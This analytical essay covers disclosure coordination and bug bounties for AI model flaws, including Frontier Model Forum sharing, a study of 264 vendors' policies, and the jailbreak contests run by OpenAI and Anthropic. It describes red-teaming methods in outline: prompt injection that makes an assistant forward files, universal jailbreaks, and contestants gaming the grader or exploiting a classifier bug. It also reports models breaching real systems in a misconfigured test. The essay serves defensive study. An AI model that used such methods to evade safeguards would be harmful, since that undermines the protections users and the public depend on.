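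The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their safeguards, test their models or find similar weaknesses in their own systems. The forum has set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and keep the exchanges within antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It kept the scope narrow so that the information would go to the teams able to act on it.

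It is hard to tell how much the members of the Frontier Model Forum share. In February 2026 the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. It did not give the number of reports, how quickly warnings arrived, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for information on how much members use the channel. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, says that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot see whether or how anyone enforces it.

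The agreement also leaves out some important developers. Three of the eight chatbots in CERT/CC's note (DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's) come from developers outside the forum. The forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. For now, a finder who reports a flaw to one member cannot assume that the other members will hear of it, and has even less reason to expect that non-members such as DeepSeek will.

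### Four announcements about one failure

Companies can all know about a problem and still fail to coordinate what they tell the public. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests run by a company called Irregular. The cause was a faulty test environment, not a jailbreak. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test systems connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in a simulation.

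Irregular told the developers in late July, and they announced the breaches separately over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Irregular then confirmed that the breaches all four developers had disclosed were part of the same issue. The Next Web, where Constantin's article appeared, had already linked the first three developers to Irregular in August.

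Until then, a reader could easily have taken the announcements for a series of unrelated escapes. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would be news about what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a supplier problem. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the models did break into real systems, but a government deciding how to respond would need to know that the incidents had a common cause.

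Some of the delay may have been justified. Each developer had to examine what its own model had done, and the companies whose systems had been breached deserved to hear before the press did. A single disclosure date would also have forced the faster developers to wait for Google. But Irregular and the developers could have agreed on a short joint notice that described the shared fault and left the details of each breach for later. Software coordinators do something similar when they publish one note covering many vendors and add each vendor's response as it arrives.

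### Three plans for a shared channel

The March 2025 paper that proposed the standard flaw report also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the center would send reports to everyone who might have to act, including training data suppliers, model developers, model-hosting websites, app makers and government agencies, before the public was told. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the disclosure window and help handle requests to extend it.

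FLARE-AI, a program that some of the same people built, does part of this job. When a finder names a model in a report, the program suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. The finder chooses among them, and the program sends the report through their interfaces or official email addresses, which saves a lot of typing. But the suggestions are based on the models the finder names, so someone who has tested only one model may still alert only one developer.

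A human coordinator can fill that gap. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage cases. CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with the other affected companies. McIlvenny expects this to provide "cross-platform examination" and says CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers and public notes. The CVE numbers will help mainly with security flaws.

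Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse, proposed in August 2026, would do the most. It would have four functions:

- **Intake.** It would accept reports all year from users and researchers, check who they were and hold them to a narrower NDA than developers now use.
- **Grading.** It would rate severity on a common scale, with outside specialists checking whether dangerous-looking answers were really dangerous.
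- **Coordination.** It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited disclosure window and help developers share repairs.
- **Reward and publication.** It would pay finders, help them publish with credit, and release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

The main differences concern who makes the decisions:

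| Question | Disclosure Coordination Center | FLARE-AI | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipients? | The center | The finder, with suggestions from the software | The clearinghouse |
| Who sets the disclosure window? | The center, for sensitive flaws | The finder and the recipients | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays finders? | Developers, through their own bounties | Nobody | The clearinghouse, with developers' money |
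| Does it exist? | No | Yes, as a demonstration version | No |

For an ordinary flaw, such as biased hiring advice, FLARE-AI may be enough, because little goes wrong if one developer acts before another. It is less suitable for a universal jailbreak, because sending the same prompt to dozens of organisations at once makes a leak more likely, and incident databases do not need the prompt. A coordinator could send it only to developers whose models it had found to be affected and give everyone else a summary.

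### Objections to a central body

**A clearinghouse that stored unrepaired flaws would attract thieves.** Anyone who broke in could steal working attacks on every major model at once. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the danger, and designed FLARE-AI to keep no copies of reports by default, though copies remain in the finder's files and every recipient's inbox. A clearinghouse would find it harder to avoid storing reports because it would have to track repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared examples for training safety classifiers.

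This is a reason for the clearinghouse to store less and to protect what it stores better. It could store prompts separately from the names of the models they work on, and delete dangerous answers once specialists had checked them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange collections of jailbreaks, so such collections would exist even without a clearinghouse.

A developer that finds a flaw in its own model may not help a competitor fix the same flaw, because it gains nothing commercially by doing so. The Frontier Model Forum says companies share less when they fear lawsuits, penalties from regulators or a loss of competitive advantage. It also warns that companies would limit what they share if sharing a finding triggered a legal duty to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan to notify governments at the same time as developers could have that effect unless the law treated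 reports to governments and reports to developers separately.

An outside finder's report avoids part of this problem, because the coordinator already has the information and does not need one developer's permission to warn another. It still needs the developers to repair the flaw. In software, CERT/CC can put pressure on an unresponsive vendor by publishing the flaw, as it did with the chatbot jailbreaks. A coordinator could not responsibly threaten to publish a prompt that produces instructions for a chemical weapon, but it could publish how long each developer had known about a serious flaw without repairing it. That would embarrass the developer without helping an attacker very much.

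A shared reporting body needs funding and someone to run it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers fund the bounties. If developers also paid the staff who graded the flaws and published repair times, they could threaten to withdraw their money after a bad result. Longpre and colleagues rightly say that such bodies need governance that competing interests can trust, but they don't say how to achieve it. One option is to let developers pay for rewards while public money covers grading and publication.

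The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsored CERT/CC's note on the chatbots, which sets a precedent for public funding. Federal initiatives have called for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and Carnegie Mellon University presents FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of that system. A body funded by the US government might struggle to win the trust of foreign developers, particularly Chinese ones. However, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave a statement in the chatbot case, dated 27 March 2025, three weeks after CERT/CC contacted it.

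## Deciding whether a bounty pays for model behaviour

Until a central body can pay finders, their rewards depend on the rules each developer writes for its own bounty. Suppose a developer receives three reports. The researcher with the email assistant shows that a hidden instruction can make the assistant forward private files. A biology student submits a jailbreak that produces detailed advice on growing a pathogen. A lawyer complains that the model invented a court case. The developer wanted none of these behaviours, but it has to decide which reports deserve money.

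The largest developers generally pay for flaws like the one in the email assistant, because it leaked private data, and exclude the other two from their public bounties. This choice affects which flaws outsiders look for, since people who hunt flaws for a living focus on those that pay. It also affects who hears about a jailbreak first, because a finder whom the developer won't pay may post it online for attention.

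### Reasons for excluding it, and the replies

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000 for security bugs. It asked people to report model safety issues through a separate form because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The description is accurate, but a report can be worth paying for even if nobody can fix the flaw directly, because a developer can use a new jailbreak to test its safety classifier or train a better one. A developer can also make the task discrete by choosing the target in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their private programmes, which pay for universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biological challenge.

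Google similarly wrote in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that abuse risks "are often inherent to product features". Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh used the phrase in the title of their study of 264 AI vendors, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, and cite it as an example of how vendors justify excluding harmful content. But Google originally used it in a programme that paid for reports of abuse risks, to explain that a feature open to abuse usually needs protection against large-scale misuse, whereas a security hole needs a fix.

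Changing how a model behaves can also take months of research. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report harmful content through the feedback buttons in Google's products. The buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and plan long-term training. A bounty form could record the same details, though, and a developer can pay once its staff confirm a flaw, without waiting for the repair. Slow repairs make bounties difficult mainly because other finders will keep reporting the same weakness while the research goes on. A developer can pay only the first finder, but the others then have to trust that it already knew about the flaw.

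An open offer to pay for jailbreaks could become expensive. If each working prompt earned $500, someone could claim $500,000 by using a program to rewrite one jailbreak a thousand ways. The $50 payments at DEF CON caused this problem on a small scale.

Bounty programmes for ordinary software are also struggling with the volume of reports. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that the Internet Bug Bounty programme had stopped taking new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, says that GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving so many of these reports. Excluding model behaviour therefore does not protect a developer from a flood of reports. Paying once for each method, however many prompts use it, would limit what a developer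 spends on jailbreaks, but skilled staff would still have to judge whether two prompts use the same method.

Vendors also doubt that much of this behaviour is serious. Piao, Li and Woods found eight vendors that excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, and quote Google's objection that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a good reason not to pay someone who gets a chatbot to swear, but it doesn't apply to the biology student's report, because the pathogen could harm people outside the conversation. OpenAI sensibly lists rude language and easily searchable facts as examples of jailbreak results it won't pay for, but its public programmes also exclude dangerous jailbreaks.

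### Reasons for paying

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any harm from a carefully tested model will presumably come from a flaw that its developer's own tests missed. Many people already look for such flaws for fun and post them on social media. A bounty would give them a reason to tell the developer first, though nobody has measured how many would.

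A developer has less to lose from a jailbreak than from some other flaws, such as one that lets someone steal its model. When someone uses a jailbroken model to make a poison, most of the harm falls on strangers. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore pay too little for reports of jailbreaks, which is an argument for outside funding or public pressure.

Paying for dangerous flaws has a drawback. A bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks pays people to produce the answers that the developer wants to suppress, which is a good reason to restrict who may take part. The essay also recommends that developers study whether their safety bounties help, because the effect may be negligible.

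The developer with three reports should probably pay for the email flaw and the jailbreak, but only thank the lawyer. Models invent facts so often that the developer learns very little from one more example. A report showing that the model invented cases far more often for Scottish law than for English law would be new information and worth a reward. Under the essay's proposal, a developer would also pay for single invented facts once its internal tests no longer found new ones.

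### What the policies of 264 vendors accept

To see how vendors make this choice, Piao, Li and Woods identified 264 companies from nine product lists published by the market research company Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on the main bounty platforms, through search engines and in "security.txt" files, where websites list their security contacts. They then checked the companies' own sites. They collected 168 documents and found 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws. Two of the researchers separately classified 100 passages to check that their categories were clear, and largely agreed.

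The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 96 vendors (36%), not even an email address for security reports. About 40% of the vendors ran some kind of bounty, and 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme. Among companies that supply models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of all vendors.

The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw they mentioned. Model extraction means copying all or part of a model by sending it queries. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to make a mistake.

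| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from small counts. The 27% for jailbreaks is 3 of 11 mentions, not 27% of all 264 vendors. For hallucinations, the study's summary gives 17%, but one acceptance and six exclusions come to 14%.

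How a flaw is labelled makes a large difference to whether a policy covers it. Policies accepted 91% of the AI flaws they described by the security rule broken, including all 17 mentions of improper data access or authorisation. The researcher with the email assistant could accurately call her finding either a prompt injection or unauthorised access to private files. She should put the unauthorised access in the title of her report, since more policies clearly cover it, and explain the hidden instruction in the body.

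Vendors that excluded AI flaws gave several reasons besides low impact. Seven said the behaviour was to be expected from the model, and five said it was not reproducible. Only two, including OpenAI, said the flaw could not be patched, although this is the reason that most clearly separates models from software.

Piao, Li and Woods call 46 vendors "proactive" because they told finders what to do with AI flaws. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and explained in detail what they wanted. Microsoft, for example, published a separate severity table for AI. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, added AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, offered an unpaid way to report flaws outside the bounty.

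The largest group, 115 vendors, had a reporting channel but were "silent" about AI. These vendors do not necessarily refuse AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it had patched one that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. The researchers call the last 103 vendors "restrictive", though only seven of them explicitly refused reports about AI. The other 96 had no reporting channel.

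Vendors that pay for AI flaws mostly use the same scale as for other flaws. Of 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used their ordinary scale, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious ordinary flaws.

### Policies lag behind research and incidents

Piao, Li and Woods found no mention of AI in a disclosure policy before December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. Academics had asked in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and public reports of AI incidents go back to at least 2012. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it would accept reports of model extraction until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

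Vendors reacted faster to jailbreaks and prompt injection. The study even lists the software company Asana as accepting prompt injections in 2020, but that date is probably wrong, because the study gives both March and June as the month and the term "prompt injection" only came into use in 2022.

The policies also cover different problems from those in the news. The researchers compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Vendors such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave much more attention to model theft and adversarial examples, which together made up less than 10% of the incidents.

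Some of this mismatch comes from the database, which relies heavily on press reports. Journalists are likely to notice a chatbot that insults people but unlikely to hear about a stolen model. Vendors may also have found flaws themselves or accepted reports of them under general rules, as Cursor did. The lag therefore shows when vendors added AI to their policies, not necessarily when they began repairing AI flaws. The lag still matters to finders, who have only the written policy to help them decide whether a report is worth their time.

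### Current programmes and prices

The study's record of policies ends in August 2025, and several large developers have changed their programmes since then.

| Programme | What it pays for | What it leaves out | Top reward | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security flaws in OpenAI's products | Model safety issues | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | $7,500 | Public |
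| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | AI attacks that alter accounts, leak data or steal models | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | Public |
| Anthropic's private bounty | Universal jailbreaks on set biological questions | Jailbreaks that do not answer those questions | $35,000 | By application or invitation, with an NDA |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Flaws in many companies' models, including jailbreaks | Some topics, such as illegal drugs, for many of the models | $15,000, but $1,000 for a jailbreak | Public |

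OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now also multiplies rewards for good reports and pays loyalty bonuses to regular contributors. The article describes these as rewards for security vulnerabilities and mentions neither jailbreaks nor the Safety Bug Bounty, so the changes do not appear to apply to reports about model behaviour. With bonuses, the top security reward is now about 23 times the top safety reward.

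By the time Google launched its programme in October 2025, it had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws. It counts a flaw as AI-related if interaction with a generative AI system is an essential part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the highest base reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app. The same attack on a standard product, such as the developer tool AI Studio, earns up to $15,000.

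SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among Google's exclusions, but Google excludes only injections that have no further effect. If hidden text in a calendar invitation makes the victim's assistant act against the victim's wishes, Google may pay a bounty for a report of that action. The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes the same scope and the same $20,000 base maximum in June 2026.

Vendors' policies can change quickly. Piao, Li and Woods quote Anthropic as actively seeking reports about the safety of its models, but its public bounty, like xAI's, now excludes jailbreaks. The $35,000 in the table comes from the essay and is available only to accepted participants. The study listed OpenAI among the vendors with only an unpaid route, but OpenAI has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

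### 0DIN, which buys flaws in other companies' models

0DIN belongs to Mozilla and pays for flaws in models that Mozilla did not build. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed 41 models and AI products from 14 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It offered $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $2,500 for using code run by a model to escape its sandbox, the sealed-off area where the code runs. The highest price, $15,000, was for extracting a model's weights or details of its architecture. It also listed a price of $100 for revealing a model's hidden standing instructions, but marked that flaw as not applicable for any of the models it named.

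These prices show that a buyer can offer money for jailbreaks without agreeing with anyone on an exact scale of harm. 0DIN sets a modest price range for the whole category and excludes topics it doesn't want to pay for. For most of the Anthropic models it lists, for example, it rejects jailbreaks that only produce information about illegal drugs. 0DIN pays far less than the $50,000 that OpenAI offers privately for a universal biological jailbreak, but it doesn't require a jailbreak to work on every question.

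A finder can sell a jailbreak of Grok to Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme, even though Grok's developer excludes jailbreaks from its own bounty. Mozilla cannot fix Grok, so the purchase protects the public only if the developer learns of the flaw and acts on it. Mozilla also cannot authorise testing of another company's model, so the finder still needs a safe harbour from that company.

### OpenAI's 50% rule

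OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays members of the public to report some harmful behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw. It covers hijacked agents, agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways around account bans. Fixing several of these problems protects OpenAI more than its users.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the top reward of $7,500 requires a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and clear recommendations for reducing it. The researcher with the email assistant can easily recommend that it ask before sending anything. Recommendations are much harder to write when the flaw depends on how OpenAI trained the model, because outsiders can't examine the training. The requirement therefore favours flaws in the product around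 the model.

OpenAI applies its 50% reproducibility threshold only to hidden text that hijacks a victim's agent or leaks the victim's data. The Effective Altruism Forum essay treats the threshold as a rule for every report and objects that terrorists would need only one successful jailbreak. That is true, but the programme excludes jailbreaks regardless of their success rate, so lowering the threshold would not make them eligible.

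The threshold is hard to defend even for the attacks it covers, because the danger also depends on how many agents an attack can reach. Suppose one malicious message works 60% of the time but can reach only 20 agents, while another works 10% of the time and can reach 10,000. The first would hijack about 12 agents and the second about 1,000, yet only the first meets the threshold.

OpenAI's rules may be less strict than its launch post suggests. As the essay quotes them, they "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows the result was not a fluke. The email flaw fails the test in the launch post but is clearly not a fluke, so the researcher could argue for payment under the rules. OpenAI could prevent such disputes by using the same wording in both places.

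The essay suggests a much lower threshold, or perhaps accepting a flaw that works once. Paying for any single success would encourage people to run scripts until something went wrong. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing it. A floor of 5% would exclude such rare events and still admit the email flaw, whose success rate is likely at least about 7%. OpenAI could then base the payment on how much harm the attack does and how many people it can reach.

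### Why the Safety Bug Bounty had paid only six rewards

By June 2026, the programme had rewarded six flaws, according to the essay, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250. That is the minimum payment, so every reward in those three months must have been $250. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported two rewards averaging $500 a few days after the launch. Those two had presumably dropped out of the three-month average by June. If the other four rewards were all $250, OpenAI had paid $2,000 in total. AI Village paid more than three times as much in two days at DEF CON.

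The essay dates the programme from July 2025, which makes its record look worse than it was. OpenAI announced the programme on 25 March 2026, and six rewards in about three months is less surprising than six in almost a year. Low average payouts are also common in bounties. Quinn found that OpenAI's security programme, which then offered up to $100,000, had recently paid an average of $590.95.

The safety programme started slowly compared with OpenAI's security bounty, which reportedly turned up 14 flaws within 24 hours of its launch (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*). The essay offers three possible explanations for the small number of safety rewards: OpenAI's systems may be robust, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may accept too little in order to save money.

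The essay presents robust systems as the likeliest explanation. The number of rewards is weak evidence for this, because the programme does not count jailbreaks and may not count hijacks that work less than half the time. An agent that obeyed one malicious email in five could appear robust in these figures. The payments at the minimum are consistent with finders turning up only minor flaws, but also with harsh grading.

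The shortage is probably due in part to how few people know about the programme. It runs on Bugcrowd, alongside OpenAI's security bounty, so people who hunt software bugs could easily come across it. AI researchers may be less likely to look there, since many of those Longpre and colleagues consulted knew little about where to report flaws. The essay recommends advertising the programme inside the chatbot, which would reach people who run into a flaw by accident.

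OpenAI is unlikely to be limiting its safety bounty to save money. It has just raised its top security payout to $172,000, and even 100 safety rewards at the maximum would cost only $750,000. But the programme could still be too narrow. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, sets a high bar for hijacked agents, asks for a remedy and keeps full discretion over payment. Together these rules leave out much of what an outsider is likely to find, so the narrow scope probably explains more than the essay suggests.

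OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing how many reports it received and why it rejected them. Very few reports would suggest that people don't know about the programme or don't think it's worth their time. If most rejected reports described jailbreaks or hijacks with success rates below 50%, the scope would be the main cause. If experienced testers had sent many in-scope reports and none held up, that would be evidence that the systems are robust. The essay also recommends that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with their reasons, to help finders decide what to send.

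## Running a bounty for jailbreaks

A developer that pays for jailbreaks needs a way to decide which ones are worth paying for. OpenAI and Anthropic run contests in which they name the model to attack, write a fixed set of dangerous questions, and reserve the main prize for a universal jailbreak, one that gets the model to answer all of them. A biology student with a jailbreak for growing a pathogen would have to show that it also works on questions she did not choose.

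Anthropic opened applications for its first contest of this kind in August 2024. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, although Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* mentions earlier payments to invited researchers. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and still listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its first that month.

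### How a contest works

The contests use several questions because making a biological or chemical weapon takes many steps, and a jailbreak that helps with only one is of limited use. Anthropic illustrates this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A real attacker could retry or look up a missing step elsewhere, so the true chance would be higher.

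The developer also needs a rule for what counts as an answer, because a model may respond to a dangerous question with something vague or wrong. Anthropic puts each question to a version of its model without safety training, and a language model turns the replies into a checklist of key facts. Another language model then grades the answer the contestant elicited against the checklist. In the 2024 contest, an answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safety training. If that model averaged 10 of 12 points, a contestant needed at least 5.

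OpenAI requires a single prompt that gets every question answered from a new chat. Since OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), the prompt has also had to avoid triggering its moderation. Anthropic accepts a strategy that needs small changes from one question to the next, so a method that wins Anthropic's contest might not earn OpenAI's main prize.

Anthropic and OpenAI both vet entrants. In 2024 Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus score applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. In 2025 OpenAI asked applicants to its contests for an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Entrants accept limits on what they may publish, and the developer decides who has won.

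### Anthropic's contest of 2024

The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. One classifier checks the user's request for unsafe content, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405, including a few it recruited outside the application process. It counted 183 as active because they sent at least 15 messages and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic explained the system's design to participants and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the report answered. For most of the contest, participants could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed.

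Anthropic estimates from usage logs and a survey that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. They sent in 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, but none contained answers to all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

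The prototype had an unfair advantage because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Customers would not have tolerated that many refusals, so the contest did not show that a usable safeguard could resist jailbreaks equally well.

The most successful contestants mostly exploited the way answers were graded. They reworded dangerous questions as innocent ones, or got the model to write answers so long that they happened to include many items on the checklist. Anthropic examined some of these answers and thought they would have been much less useful to a weapon-maker than answers from the unguarded model.

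One reported jailbreak did seem to get all ten questions answered. Anthropic traced this to a software error that let up to 128 tokens (words and word fragments) through after the classifier had flagged the answer, and did not count it as a universal jailbreak. That makes sense in a test of classifiers, but a contest should pay for such a finding because attackers can exploit a flaw in any part of the system and users depend on all of it. Anthropic later concluded that bugs in the surrounding software can amount to effective jailbreaks.

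### The public test of February 2025

Anthropic next let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. This test had eight questions, all on chemical weapons, and presumably used a later, less restrictive version of the classifiers. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who never passed it.

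On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed all eight, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal. It judged another borderline because the entrant had to feed the model parts of one answer and substantially change the prompt for other questions. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total, including extra prizes for the two who had not won an announced prize.

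The automatic marker made some mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the marker would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people who hit a refusal tried again, so these errors probably had little effect on the outcome.

Contestants had two advantages over a real attacker. They quickly learned from the marker whether an answer was good, whereas a would-be poisoner might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and block methods that worked.

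### Anthropic's later rounds

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a bounty of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round closed on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new private programme for Claude Opus 4. In its report on that model's safeguards, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said only that the bounty and other testing had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks".

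In January 2026, Anthropic published figures comparing four versions of the classifiers. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave.

| Safeguard | Model | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
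| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A check on the model's internal activity, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row probably includes the May 2025 round, since the model and type of safeguard match. By their own estimates, the finders spent an average of 27 hours on each of its four universal jailbreaks. The only universal jailbreak against the second safeguard took 100 hours.

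Serious jailbreaks per attempt fell by almost three-quarters between the first row and the last, but one jailbreak is too few to establish a rate. If the first and last safeguards were equally strong and every attempt had the same chance of success, the last would do this well or better about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the contest as it went, replacing four of the eight questions, giving entrants practice questions with their checklists, and raising the maximum reward to $35,000. The practice material and higher reward should have made the later contests a harder test, which slightly strengthens the case that the safeguards improved.

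Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bounty for jailbreaks that would help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, citing the model's safety documentation, adds that entrants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a separate short trial.

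### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has announced four rounds, beginning with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

| Applications opened | Model | Questions | Top reward | Result on OpenAI's bounty pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | None |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | None |
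| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, as a continuing private programme | A fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 | None |

The announcements contain no information on how many people took part or whether anybody won. When OpenAI doubled the $25,000 reward in July 2026, it did not say whether anyone had claimed the original. OpenAI may have raised it because $25,000 had attracted too few good entrants, or because it wanted more testing of a more capable model.

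The GPT-5.5 round may have been easier to win than the earlier ones because it had half as many questions. If a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each question, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 33% chance of working on all five questions but only an 11% chance of working on all ten. A stronger safeguard or harder questions could have offset this.

OpenAI also gives finders less certainty about payment for partial successes. In its two 2025 contests, it promised $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered with several prompts, but it listed no such prize for GPT-5.5. Someone whose prompt gets four of five questions answered is paid only at the company's discretion. Anthropic scales its payments to the number of questions answered, so contestants have more reason to report a partial jailbreak.

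### What a contest without a winner shows

A contest without a winner may mean that the safeguard is strong, but it can also mean that too few skilled people entered or that the money was not worth their time. For example, no entrant found a universal jailbreak for the third safeguard in Anthropic's comparison, but Anthropic acknowledges that expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

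The number of entrants limits what a developer can conclude from a bounty. None of the 183 active participants won in 2024. By Wilson's method, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% among similar people making a similar effort. If 10,000 such people attacked the model, as many as 200 might succeed, and any of them could post the method publicly.

Pay is the other limit. The 2024 contest paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public test paid about $15 per hour. Those averages include people who earned nothing, and some entrants no doubt took part for the challenge. Even so, many specialists could earn more elsewhere. A criminal group, by contrast, might spend months on a jailbreak it expected to use repeatedly. Doubling the reward helps only if entrants think they have a reasonable chance of winning it.

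Partial results help separate these explanations. The safeguard is probably strong if 200 experienced people each spend 25 hours and nobody gets past the second question, but a contest in which ten people try for an afternoon shows very little. Anthropic has published most of the figures needed to judge this. OpenAI could do the same by publishing the number of active entrants, their hours and the best score, none of which would reveal any prompts.

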